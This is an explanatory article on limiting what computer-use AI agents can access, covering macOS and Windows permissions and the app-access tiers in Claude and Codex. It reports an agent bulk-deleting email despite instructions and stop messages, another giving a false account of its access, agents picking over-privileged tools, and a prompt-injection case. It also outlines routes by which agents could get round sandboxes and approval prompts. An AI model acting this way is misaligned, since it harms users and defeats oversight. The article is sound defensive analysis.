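# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents that use a computer

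## What a computer-use agent can reach and what a permission limits

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, often alongside direct software tools. A person types a request, such as sorting a folder or filling in an expenses form, and the agent carries it out using the apps on the machine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all released such agents, some as previews. An agent could do most of what its user can do at the keyboard, so somebody has to decide what it may see, change and send, and be able to withdraw that access later. Operating-system security researchers had written down most of the ideas for doing this by the mid-1970s. Those ideas are harder to apply to agents, mainly because nobody knows beforehand which steps an agent will take.

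### The screenshot-and-click loop

The model inside the agent takes in text and images and returns text. It acts on the computer only through an ordinary program, which turns that text into mouse and keyboard events. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the cycle. The developer's program sends the model a task (the example is saving a picture of a cat to the desktop) and offers it 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing and zooming in on part of the screen. The model replies with a structured request, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down. The program performs the click and returns the result, usually with a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop runs until the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

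The model can also request several actions in one reply, such as clicking on a search box, typing into it and taking a screenshot. Because one reply can complete a multistep action, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to place that check before each action. The check is difficult because a click request gives only a pair of coordinates, which don't show whether the click will open a menu or submit a payment.

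An agent can act through more than the screen. Anthropic's example also gives the model a text editor and a shell, a command line for running programs and changing files without opening a window. Many agents also have connectors, which are direct software links to an app or online service. Connectors often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to discover what operations a service offers and call them by name. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude may use the screen when it has no connector or tool for the job.

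Limiting one way an agent can use a computer does not automatically limit the others. In Codex, OpenAI's agent, the user's list of allowed apps controls what the agent can see and click, while separate settings control file reads, file edits and shell commands. Depending on those settings, an agent kept out of the file manager could still read the same files through the shell.

### Whose access the agent uses

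By default, an agent mostly works with its user's access, because operating systems generally run a program with the rights of the account that started it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it. But Anthropic warns that this boundary is only a permission prompt, and that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

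Online accounts work in much the same way. OpenAI recommends that users sign in beforehand to the apps and services they want Codex to use. This makes runs smoother, but it also means the agent can get into an account such as the user's email without having to log in.

Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, argued that desktop operating systems lack strong boundaries between the programs one person runs. Separate user accounts would provide a boundary, but in practice people do all their work in one account. Alpert found no good way to give an agent access to everything except the bank, the password manager and a few stored keys. Operating systems do require permission for some capabilities, such as screen recording, but a computer-use agent needs many of those permissions.

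Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview, off by default, in which each agent runs under its own account and in its own desktop session. The agent can request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. It has less access than it would under the user's own account, but it can still reach any folder open to all authenticated users and, by default, any app available to everyone on the machine.

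The gap between what an agent can reach and what it needs is easiest to measure in a cloud service. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. If the user connects it with a classic access token that grants broad repository rights, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools.

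### Least privilege, and why agents make it harder

This token violates the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They also pointed out that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit.

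Two other principles from their paper recur in agent design. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until someone grants it, which is what "off by default" means in a settings menu. Complete mediation requires the system to check authorization every time a program tries to access something, even a file it has opened before.

Least privilege was hard to achieve long before AI agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged. In those cases, though, someone could have worked out which permissions were needed, because a programmer writes an ordinary program's steps before it runs and can list the access they require.

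An agent starts without a list of the permissions it will need. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about skills, the written recipes that users install to teach an agent a new kind of task. The model picks the tools as it follows a skill, so the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model and the context. Needs also change from one request to the next. A GitHub assistant that only had to read issues in the morning may have to write code in the afternoon to repair a failing build, and may then need access to another repository. A permission that covers all of these tasks is too broad for any one of them. If the permission is narrow, the agent has to ask the user for more access, and users tend to approve such requests.

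Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the privileges a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases even though a less privileged one would have been enough.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that enterprises settled for giving people access by role because no one could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software could work out the permissions when the task is assigned. The paper's evaluation found this feasible. The difficulty is reading the task correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it can be unclear how to divide up a task, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user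 intended.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for access that fits the current task and changes as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for any increase. That seems like the right aim, but it leaves open who or what decides whether access fits the task.

### The parts of a grant

A grant is a permission given to an agent, defined by its scope (what it covers), duration (how long it lasts) and grantor (who gave it).

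The smallest unit of scope is an operation paired with a resource, such as reading one repository. Parkinson and colleagues call this pair a permission and define a grant as a decision that confers one or more permissions. Scope can be much finer than a choice of tools. A grant to send one particular draft to one address, for example, allows far less than a grant to use email. Besides the choice of tool, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* covers whether the current step needs the tool at all, which recipient, file path or amount the agent may put into the call, how much of the output goes back to the model, and how much authority a helper agent receives.

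A permission can last for a single action, a session, a set period, or indefinitely. When a Codex user picks "Always allow" for an app, the permission covers that app and lasts until the user removes it. A Claude Code user who approves a command once permits only that one action.

The person who grants an agent's permissions is not always the person using the computer. Only an administrator can turn on the Windows agent setting, and doing so enables it for every user of the device. Under Microsoft's principles, agent privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound" and never exceed those of the user who started the agent.

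### Three ways an agent does harm

The most obvious risk is model error, where the agent misreads the screen or acts on false information. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, which on a live desktop could lead it to type into the wrong window.

Overreach is an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for, with no attacker involved. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a user study that simulated a day of 18 agent actions, seven of which were overreach. Two of the seven read financial data or personal communications that the assigned task did not require.

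In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a page, file or message, and the agent wrongly treats it as instructions. Computer-use agents are vulnerable to this because the model receives whatever appears in a screenshot along with the user's request. Anthropic trains its models to resist injection and scans screenshots for it, but still tells developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A read-only token limited to that public repository would have stopped the attack.

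That token would also have stopped a confused or overeager agent, because it blocks the access regardless of why the agent attempted it. This is the main attraction of permissions over defences that try to make the model behave safely.

### An instruction is not a limit

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for superintelligence at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began running shell commands to delete messages in bulk. One command targeted everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list.

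Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, then telling the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while the commands continued. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

She said the cause was compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The large inbox triggered this, and the summary left out her instruction.

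The evidence comes from Yue herself, and later versions differ on the extent of the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete her emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a conference speaker as saying the agent deleted the entire inbox, which is more than the screenshot shows. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". In every version, the agent had working delete access to the mailbox from the start, and the only limit on its use of that access was a sentence in its context.

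Pirch and colleagues explain that written instructions are weak protection because they affect the computer only through the model, so later context can override them. Yan draws a similar lesson from the incident and adds that a human may intervene too late once an agent is running on its own. Yue's stop messages were also only text for the model, and apparently nothing outside the model acted on them.

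A permission monitor is software outside the model that checks each action against the permissions currently granted before the action takes effect. Pirch and colleagues compare this to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the agent's runtime as the kernel, the core program that decides what any user may access. Yan built a small version for connectors. It sits between the agent and the service and labels each tool by its likely consequence, such as spending or deleting. When the agent calls a tool, the monitor looks up the user's rule and forwards the call, asks the user or blocks it. If the labelling fails, it asks the user.

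Yue's request needed only read access. If a monitor had enforced read-only access on every route to the mailbox, the delete commands would have failed regardless of what the summary left out. However, it matters where the monitor runs. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code handling untrusted input. Withholding the credential is more reliable, because the agent cannot misuse a credential it was never given.

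### Misuse of access that was rightly granted

If Yue had read the suggestions and told the agent to go ahead, it would have needed delete access, and permission to delete from the inbox also covers messages that should be kept. A narrower permission could name the exact messages, provided someone checks the list, but many tasks have no such list. For example, an agent that may write to a client can send that client something false or confidential, and a monitor that checks only the recipient won't catch it.

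Permissions that are reasonable individually can also be dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. Parkinson and colleagues point to another combination, which is access to private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction and carry it out using only access it properly holds. They propose forbidding an agent from holding all three within one session. Access the agent has already given up still counts, because whatever it read remains in its context.

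## Operating-system permissions that start switched off

macOS does not give a newly installed app everything its user can reach. The camera, the microphone, the user's messages and many other things stay closed to the app until the user opens them. Apple built these controls long before AI agents arrived. MacRumors' *Apple Details Upcoming Privacy and Security Protections in macOS Mojave* (2018) describes how that version began requiring apps to get the user's approval before they used the camera or microphone, or read the Mail database, message history or Safari data. Windows was slower to put such limits on ordinary desktop programs, and Microsoft is still testing some of them.

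A part of macOS called TCC (Transparency, Consent and Control) decides what each app is permitted to do. When an app tries to list the files in a protected folder, a system process intercepts the call and passes it to TCC, which checks the app's permissions (The Eclectic Light Company, *Privacy: How locations are protected*, 2026). Because TCC is a permission monitor that runs outside the app, a refusal holds whatever the model inside the app tries next.

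TCC does not step in when the user picks a file in the standard Open window, because choosing the file counts as consent. The Mac developer Tsai notes in *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access* that access given this way may not appear in System Settings and can persist after the app quits.

### What each permission exposes

These are the main macOS permissions that a computer-use agent may ask for.

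| Permission | What an app can do with it | Why an agent might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Take photos and video | To look at something the user holds up |
| Microphone | Record sound in the room | To take spoken instructions or meeting notes |
| Screen & System Audio Recording | Capture the display and the sound other apps play | To get the screenshots it works from |
| Input Monitoring | Follow the keyboard, mouse and trackpad while the user works in other apps | To respond to shortcut keys |
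| Files & Folders | Open files in particular places, such as Desktop, Documents or Downloads | To sort or edit files |
| Automation | Send commands to another app and get at its data and documents | To work in an app without clicking |
| Accessibility | Operate other apps through their windows, menus and buttons | To click and type |
| Full Disk Access | Open files across the whole Mac, including other apps' data | To search messages, mail and browsing history |

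macOS attaches each of these permissions to an app, not to a task. If a user gives an agent app the microphone in order to dictate, the app still has the microphone while it files invoices. The same goes for the camera. Neither permission reveals any files, but both can record people who happen to be in the room and have never heard of the agent.

Screen recording exposes more than an agent usually needs. A screenshot of the whole display captures the chat window next to the spreadsheet and any notification that pops up. The permission is also broader than necessary for ordinary software. A program that only needs to read window titles may have to request screen-recording permission, according to *macOS 27.3: Entwickler kritisieren Apples neue Zugriffsabfragen* on the German news site ifun.

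An app can also change hands after the user has approved it. The developer of Bartender, a Mac utility that had long needed permission to record the screen, sold it in 2024 without telling users. Pixel Envy's *Permissions Pollution* suggests that this sale may be why Apple then added a weekly prompt about screen recording to macOS Sequoia. But the prompt did not show the developer's name, so it could not have alerted anyone to the sale. Pixel Envy worried that users would get into the habit of accepting it.

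For some data, Apple has since replaced the prompt with a refusal. In 2023, according to WWDC Notes' *What's new in privacy*, macOS asked the user when one app tried to read another app's data, and the approval lasted until the app closed. Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains that macOS 27 denies access without a prompt if the files belong to a different developer's app, and the user has to allow it in Privacy & Security settings. The denial looks like a missing file, so an agent could easily report that the file doesn't exist.

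### How two permissions undo the others

Apple defines Full Disk Access as access to all files on a user's Mac, including Time Machine backups, certain administrative settings, and data from Mail, Messages, Safari and Home. It exists mainly for backup software, which needs to read the whole disk.

When an app asks for a protected folder, TCC first checks whether the app has Full Disk Access. If it does, the separate switch for Documents makes no practical difference. Apps with Full Disk Access also never triggered the 2023 prompt about other apps' data. Before macOS 27, an attacker with Full Disk Access could alter the file where macOS stored the user's privacy settings to grant further permissions. According to a comment Tsai reproduces in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Apple has now moved that file out of reach.

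*Permissions, privacy and TCC* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2025) notes that Full Disk Access cannot override the older file permissions that set which accounts may open a file. Those permissions rarely restrict an agent, though, because it normally runs under the account that owns the files. The article also says that turning on Full Disk Access is usually the simplest fix when an app has trouble with a folder, but that this can leave many apps with access they don't need. It recommends checking the list of apps with Full Disk Access from time to time.

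The Accessibility permission also undoes narrower limits, because it is designed to let software operate everything. Apple created it for assistive technology, such as software for people who can't use a mouse, and renamed it "Device Control and Data Access" in macOS 27. According to Apple's description, reproduced in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), the permission lets an app send email, change contacts and photos, record the screen, track what the user types and which websites they visit, and operate every other app.

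The software developer Wojciech Kulik considers warnings of this kind misleading. As ifun reports in *macOS 27.3: Apples neue Warnhinweise führen in die Irre*, the permission does not directly open protected files, allow screen recording or capture what the user types into protected password fields. The correction is fair but matters less for an agent than for a tool that rearranges windows, because an agent can in effect use the access of every app it can operate. An agent that can't open the Messages database can open the Messages app and scroll through the messages. If it has no camera permission, it can start a recording in a video-call app that has it.

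Agents that run shell commands can also get access through another app. A command-line tool has no window in which macOS could show a prompt, so TCC applies the permissions of the ordinary app responsible for the tool. For most commands this is Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: protected folders* (2026) explains. A user who gave Terminal Full Disk Access for a backup script has therefore also given that access to a coding agent started from Terminal.

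### The dispute over Muse and private messages

These permissions became the subject of a public argument in September 2026. Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., was testing Muse, Meta's new AI agent, on an iPhone and on a Mac mini that he keeps for trying out agents. He had been texting a podcast co-host about the iPhone 18 Pro and his decision to keep the previous year's model. Muse then suggested that he write an article about it and offered to do the research.

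Aten said he had not allowed Muse to read his messages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. When he asked Muse how it knew about the conversation, it replied that the Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the information to the phone. It denied having access to his chat history. Aten later found that Muse was syncing a local Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He said he had never given the app Full Disk Access, which macOS should require before any app can read that database.

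Meta rejected this. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, said Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, David Singleton, a Meta executive, added that even a bug in the app could not bypass these protections. He also said Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

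In *Muse privacy and trust*, Mac developer Reece (2026) then tested the central claim. He added code to his own app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's app sandbox, to try to read the Messages database on his Mac, but macOS blocked it. He then tried to control Terminal from the app, in case Muse had borrowed another app's Full Disk Access. macOS showed a confirmation prompt, which he thought Aten would have noticed.

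Reece's test supports Meta's account of how macOS normally behaves, but it can't show what happened on Aten's Mac mini. The switch may have been on without Aten realizing it, or something may have gone wrong that nobody has identified. Reece was fairly confident that Muse does not read the database without permission, but said it was very hard to work out the cause afterward.

The case shows that an agent's own account of its access is poor evidence. Muse gave a confident explanation that neither Aten nor Meta accepted. A user has to check the operating system's settings to find out what an agent can read. Disputes like this one would be easier to settle if macOS gave users a readable history of when each permission changed and which app used it.

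### Apple's warning and the macOS 27.3 changes

Within days of the dispute, Apple published a notice saying that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose everything on a user's system "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Apple added that access to communication apps also compromises the privacy of the people users communicate with, who never see a permission prompt. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* notes that desktop agents including OpenClaw and Muse often encourage users to turn the permission on, and that Apple did not name Muse or Meta.

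Apple expected the risk to grow substantially as agents became more capable, and promised controls that would require "very explicit user action". Full Disk Access already required deliberate action. Shivam (2026) explains in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* that an app cannot grant itself this access in code, and that the user has to add the app in System Settings. In October, it was unclear whether Apple would offer narrower choices or only more prominent warnings.

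In the second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November 2026, Apple split the Device Control and Data Access setting into two. One, again called Accessibility, is for assistive technology. The other, System & App Protection Override, is for apps that automate tasks by controlling other apps, including most computer-use agents. With this setting, the user can choose which apps the agent may control, for example Mail but not Messages.

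Users can also make an app ask each time it needs access. macOS now shows an indicator in the menu bar while an app is using the override setting to operate another app. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* reports that several early testers disliked the indicator because they could not dismiss it, even for a window manager they had already approved. A persistent indicator is useful when an agent is working in the background, but users who run a window manager all day will probably learn to ignore it.

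The procedure for granting Full Disk Access became much longer, as *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* shows (Tsai, 2026). After the user adds an app, the default button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to selected folders. To give the app the whole disk, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" and then a red OK button for each type of data at risk. The user can then click "Turn On Full Disk Access", enter a password and confirm once more. Afterward, a red stop sign stays next to the app in the Files & Folders settings.

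According to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, users see a warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app they are adding. They must approve items one by one, including reading, changing, deleting and exporting all data, and viewing hidden and recently deleted photos.

Developers disagreed about the result. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, thought the changes gave users more control over their Macs. Kulik counted nine clicks to approve an app that controls other apps, which had previously been fairly simple. He objected that the screens mix the access an app actually receives with what a malicious app could conceivably do. For instance, they warn about bank and health websites. He also pointed out that Apple shows the same warnings for apps from its own store, although technical restrictions greatly limit how much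 those apps can control others.

Tsai complained mainly that, in beta 2, an app couldn't tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had allowed. The developer had to write instructions for the user to follow in System Settings. Apple told users to contact the developer if they weren't sure what to choose. An agent makes this harder, because the developer doesn't know what the user will ask it to do.

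The choices limit which locations an app can access, but Tsai found no read-only option, so an agent that only needs to search old invoices can also overwrite them. Other developers whose views ifun collected also want read-only access, permissions that expire automatically, and a way to permanently block access to certain folders. They note that a file-search tool may need only the locations of files, not their contents.

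The third beta, in early December, addressed part of this by introducing Private Folders. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, describes the feature as a way for apps to request particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. When an app asks for the folder that holds the user's mail or messages, the prompt shows the number of items inside, the date of the oldest, and a notice that the app will also be able to read future messages. According to Pplware's *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app*, network drives and removable disks now have their own prompts too.

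A count is more informative than a general warning such as "all your data", which applies equally to every Mac. A user who saw a figure of 40,000 emails going back to 2011 would know what they were putting at risk. The feature is only days old, so we don't yet know whether the count changes anyone's decision.

Backup and assistive apps can avoid the new procedure by applying to Apple for an entitlement, a special authorization built into the app, that keeps the earlier behaviour for new installations. Known apps of these kinds keep that behaviour for now without applying. More importantly for agents, every permission that users granted before the update stays in force, so someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September gets none of the new limits unless they change the setting.

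Apple had not released macOS 27.3 by early December, though TecnoAndroid expects the final version before the end of the month (*macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*). The details are still changing. In beta 2, users could turn off the warnings, the app-by-app limits and the indicator through hidden system flags, some of which beta 3 removed. Beta 3 also made approval slightly easier by listing the apps that had recently asked for access.

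### Agent folders and device access on Windows

Microsoft built a separate account and workspace for agents instead of adding limits to a permission that ordinary apps already used. Both stay unavailable until an administrator turns on the experimental agent setting. In the earliest preview, turning on that setting also gave agents read and write access to six of the user's folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos) when they needed them. Withdrawing that access meant turning the whole feature off.

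Later preview builds separated the two decisions. By default, an agent now needs the user's consent to access files in these folders. Each agent has its own settings page, with options to always allow access, ask every time, or never allow it. Agents also need the user's permission to run connectors to Windows apps and tools.

However, each of the three choices applies to all six folders. A user who wants an agent to tidy Downloads must also give it access to Documents, which probably contains sensitive files such as tax returns, and must let it change files as well as read them. Choosing "ask every time" doesn't help, because the prompt still covers all six folders. This falls short of Microsoft's principle of granular privileges, and the company says it will add finer controls before general release. macOS users can already allow or refuse access to Desktop, Documents and Downloads separately.

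The consent prompt also applies only to agents that run in Microsoft's workspace. An agent installed as an ordinary desktop program runs in the user's own account and can open the user's files without the prompt.

Windows long gave each Microsoft Store app its own switches for the camera, microphone and location, but traditional desktop programs, known as Win32 apps, shared what TechRadar's *Windows 11 is getting a much needed change to privacy settings* calls a master switch, which allowed or refused all of them together. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is getting a major privacy upgrade* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to give Discord, a chat app, access to the microphone without also giving it to the Chrome browser, which Windows privacy settings did not allow.

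This arrangement was especially bad for agents because anyone who made video calls in a desktop program had to leave the master switch on, and that approval also covered any desktop agent they installed later.

In August 2026 Microsoft started testing separate permission switches for each desktop program. Windows Latest tested them with two browsers, Edge and Brave, in an experimental preview build and confirmed that they worked for camera, microphone and location. Testers also saw permission prompts like those on a phone. Microsoft now darkens the screen slightly and shows these requests in a system-modal window so that they are harder to overlook. According to Privacy Guides' *Windows is Testing New Privacy Protections For Apps* (2026), users will be able to grant or withdraw access for individual apps.

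Some agents add their own switches. Shivam describes three profiles in OpenClaw's Windows setup, of which only "Full access" includes the camera, location and browser control. Users can then adjust each capability, for example by always allowing location but having the agent ask before every screen capture. These settings help, but they are part of the agent's software, and only the operating system's switch still works if that software has a bug or an attacker takes it over.

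### What switching off by default achieves

A permission that is off by default prevents access that nobody decided to give. Reece's app could not read his messages, although he had written it for that purpose. If the user never allowed microphone access and an attacker uses text on a web page to instruct an agent to record the room, the direct attempt fails even if the model doesn't recognize the attack.

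A permission that starts switched off protects users only until they first need something it controls, so it matters how much access they grant by turning it on. Full Disk Access was off by default throughout the Muse dispute, but a user who wanted an agent to search their messages also had to give it access to Safari data and backups. Apple's "Choose Folders" button is therefore probably more useful than its red warnings, because even people who click through without reading end up closer to limited access, while warnings work only on people who read them.

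Splitting permissions helps only if the agent does not also hold a broad one. Suppose a user lets an agent control Mail but not Messages, and also grants it screen recording so it can see what it is doing. Its screenshots will include any conversation left open on screen. If the agent also has Full Disk Access, it can read the Messages database directly. macOS shows these permissions on separate pages of System Settings, so users have to work out the combined effect for themselves.

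The person who turns on a permission may not be the person whose data it exposes. On Windows, an administrator turns on the agent feature for everyone, though in newer builds each agent must still ask for access to files. Organizations that manage their employees' Apple devices can now bundle several permissions into a single request, which shows the organization's name, the app's name and a reason. If the employee selects Allow, Apple applies the organization's defaults for permissions such as accessibility, camera and microphone without further prompts. An employee who declines gets the usual separate prompts. One carefully considered request may well be better than eight hurried ones, but it lets a single click grant most of the access an agent would need to watch, listen and act.

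The Mac's permission settings also sometimes malfunction. Tsai still gets support requests from customers who added an app for Full Disk Access and then couldn't find it in the list. On his test Mac, several copies of his own app appeared as separate, indistinguishable entries, and removing one removed the others. When the list is wrong, users can't be sure which permissions an agent has. Tsai says resetting the permissions often fails, and when it succeeds it may also erase the user's other choices. This gives people a reason to leave a broad permission in place once it works.

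Even with a perfectly kept list, the operating system can check only whether an agent is allowed to control Mail. Summarizing the inbox and replying to every message in it both require that permission, so the system can't check which one the user wanted.

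## Levels of control inside an approved app

An agent that can scroll through Mail but can't type in it could summarize the inbox without being able to write a reply. macOS doesn't offer this restriction, but the agent's own software could, because it can tell which app a click is meant for and whether the next action is a click or a keystroke. Anthropic has built such limits into Claude, though not for mail apps. OpenAI's Codex asks the user to approve each app and gets full use of the approved ones, but there are a few things it can't operate even with approval.

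### How Claude gets access to an app

Computer use in Claude is off by default. If a task needs the screen, Claude tells the user it could do it with the feature turned on, according to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the manual for the desktop version of Claude Code. On a Mac, the user turns on a switch in the app's settings and then grants two macOS permissions, Accessibility and Screen Recording. On Windows, the switch takes effect immediately and the system requires no permissions, so Claude's own limits matter more there.

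Even with the feature turned on, Claude needs the user's approval for each app it uses in a session. The first time it needs an app, a prompt appears and the user chooses "Allow for this session" or "Deny". In the command-line version, the prompt shows the apps Claude wants to control, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and the number of other apps Claude will hide while it works (Anthropic, *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*). Claude can request several apps together, and the user can approve them all at once.

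In the desktop version, the prompt also shows the app's access tier, a fixed level of control that depends on the type of app.

| Tier | Kind of app | What Claude can do |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Browsers and trading platforms | See the app in screenshots |
| Click only | Terminals and code editors | Click and scroll, but not type or use keyboard shortcuts |
| Full control | Everything else | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts |

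Users can't change the tiers, so they can't raise one by mistake when they're in a hurry or because an attacker tricked them. But the categories are coarse. "Everything else" includes calculators, mail apps and apparently password managers. Anthropic advises users not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps, but it doesn't list a lower tier for them, so Claude can probably type in a bank's desktop app if the user approves it.

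### The reasons for the ceilings

Anthropic says it limits browsers and terminals to steer Claude toward tools made for those jobs. Claude Code has its own browser pane, a Chrome extension and a shell tool, and each has checks that screen control would bypass. In the browser pane, for example, the user approves each site separately, and a safety classifier reviews Claude's clicks and typing on external pages. The pane also starts with a clean profile, without the user's saved logins. If Claude could type into the user's everyday browser through the screen, it would avoid the site approvals and could use those logins.

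The same applies to terminals. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections they can reach, but a command that Claude typed into a Terminal window would run outside the sandbox.

Anthropic gives no separate reason for the limit on trading platforms, but it is probably that a mistaken trade costs money and is hard to undo. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid stock trading, and a view-only tier still applies when that training fails. Anthropic warns that the training isn't absolute and that users shouldn't rely on it as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps.

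Click-only access can still let Claude run code. One click on a code editor's Run button executes whatever is in the open file, which Claude may have just written with its file tools. Anthropic seems to recognize this, because its prompt for terminals and code editors includes the warning "Equivalent to shell access", even though Claude can't type in those apps.

### Trading apps: view only or blocked

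Anthropic's documents differ on how much access Claude has to trading apps. Both Claude Code manuals list these apps as view only. The help article for Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app meant for general office work, says Claude can't use investment, trading or cryptocurrency apps by default.

The help article is newer than the Claude Code manuals. It includes the Ultra plan, which the manuals don't mention, and describes a more recent settings layout. So in Cowork, trading apps currently start out blocked. The article also covers Claude Code but refers readers to the manuals for details, so it is less clear which rule applies there. Both accounts could be correct if a trading app starts out blocked and becomes view only once the user unblocks it, but Anthropic doesn't describe it that way. The difference matters to anyone with a brokerage app, because a view-only agent can still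 read their holdings.

In the desktop app, users can also block an app themselves by adding it to a list. Claude's requests to use that app then fail without a permission prompt. The command-line version doesn't have this list yet.

### Finder and System Settings

Approving some apps gives Claude access to far more than the app's own windows. When Claude asks for Finder, the Mac's file manager, the prompt shows the warning "Can read or write any file". For System Settings, the warning is that the app can change system settings. Anthropic doesn't block either app, so the user decides whether the task justifies the access.

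Claude needs access to Finder even to click on the desktop or the Dock, the Mac's row of icons for opening apps. A user who only wants Claude to open something from the Dock therefore has to approve an app that can move or delete any of their files.

System Settings contains the macOS permission switches, so an agent with full control of that app could try to grant itself more permissions. macOS requires a password to grant Full Disk Access, and Claude wouldn't have that password unless the user supplied it, but not every setting requires one.

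### What Codex cannot operate

Codex has no tiers, so approving an app lets Codex both see it and act in it. The user first installs a plugin and grants the same two macOS permissions, and Codex then asks before using each app. OpenAI's *Computer Use* adds that Codex may ask again before sensitive or disruptive actions.

Codex has only a few firm limits. It can't automate terminal apps or itself, authenticate as an administrator, or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. OpenAI says that automating a terminal or Codex could bypass Codex's security policies. Codex's shell commands normally run under sandbox and approval settings, which wouldn't apply to a command typed into Terminal. If Codex could click in its own window, it could press "Always allow" on its own request.

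Similarly, without the ban on answering system permission prompts, an agent with the Accessibility permission might press the Allow button itself when macOS displays a request for microphone access.

OpenWork, another desktop agent, excludes nearly the same things: terminal apps, system permission settings and OpenWork itself. The command-line version of Claude Code deals with part of this problem by leaving its terminal window out of screenshots, so text from the session can't feed back into the model.

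The two products treat several kinds of app quite differently.

| App | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | View only | Full use once approved |
| Terminal | Click only, with a warning | Never |
| Trading platform | View only, or blocked by default | Full use once approved |
| Finder | Full control, with a warning | Full use once approved |
| System Settings | Full control, with a warning | Use once approved, but no administrator login and no approving of privacy prompts |

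Codex's rule for terminals is stricter and easier to understand than Claude's, but Claude's rule for browsers is more cautious. In an approved browser, Codex can act on any site where the user is already signed in, and OpenAI warns that sites may treat its clicks and form submissions as the user's own. To avoid this, a user can have Codex work in a different browser with no saved logins.

### Changes since Codex moved into ChatGPT

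OpenAI merged the Codex and ChatGPT apps in mid-2026. Computer use is now a plugin in the ChatGPT desktop app, alongside separate plugins for the built-in browser and Chrome. Users still choose which apps ChatGPT may operate, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* shows where to remove an app from the always-allowed list. The exclusions for terminals and system prompts come from the documentation for the earlier Codex app and don't appear in the later guides, so some may have changed.

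The merged app also has a setting that lets ChatGPT control any app on the computer. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a test with this setting on and the general permission level left at its default. ChatGPT operated Spotify, Adobe InDesign, Keynote and the Mac App Store. Two other checks remained. ChatGPT still asked before it opened apps or wrote files, often enough to irritate the tester, and macOS asked for permission before ChatGPT could control Keynote. The tester would turn the setting on for a specific job and then off again.

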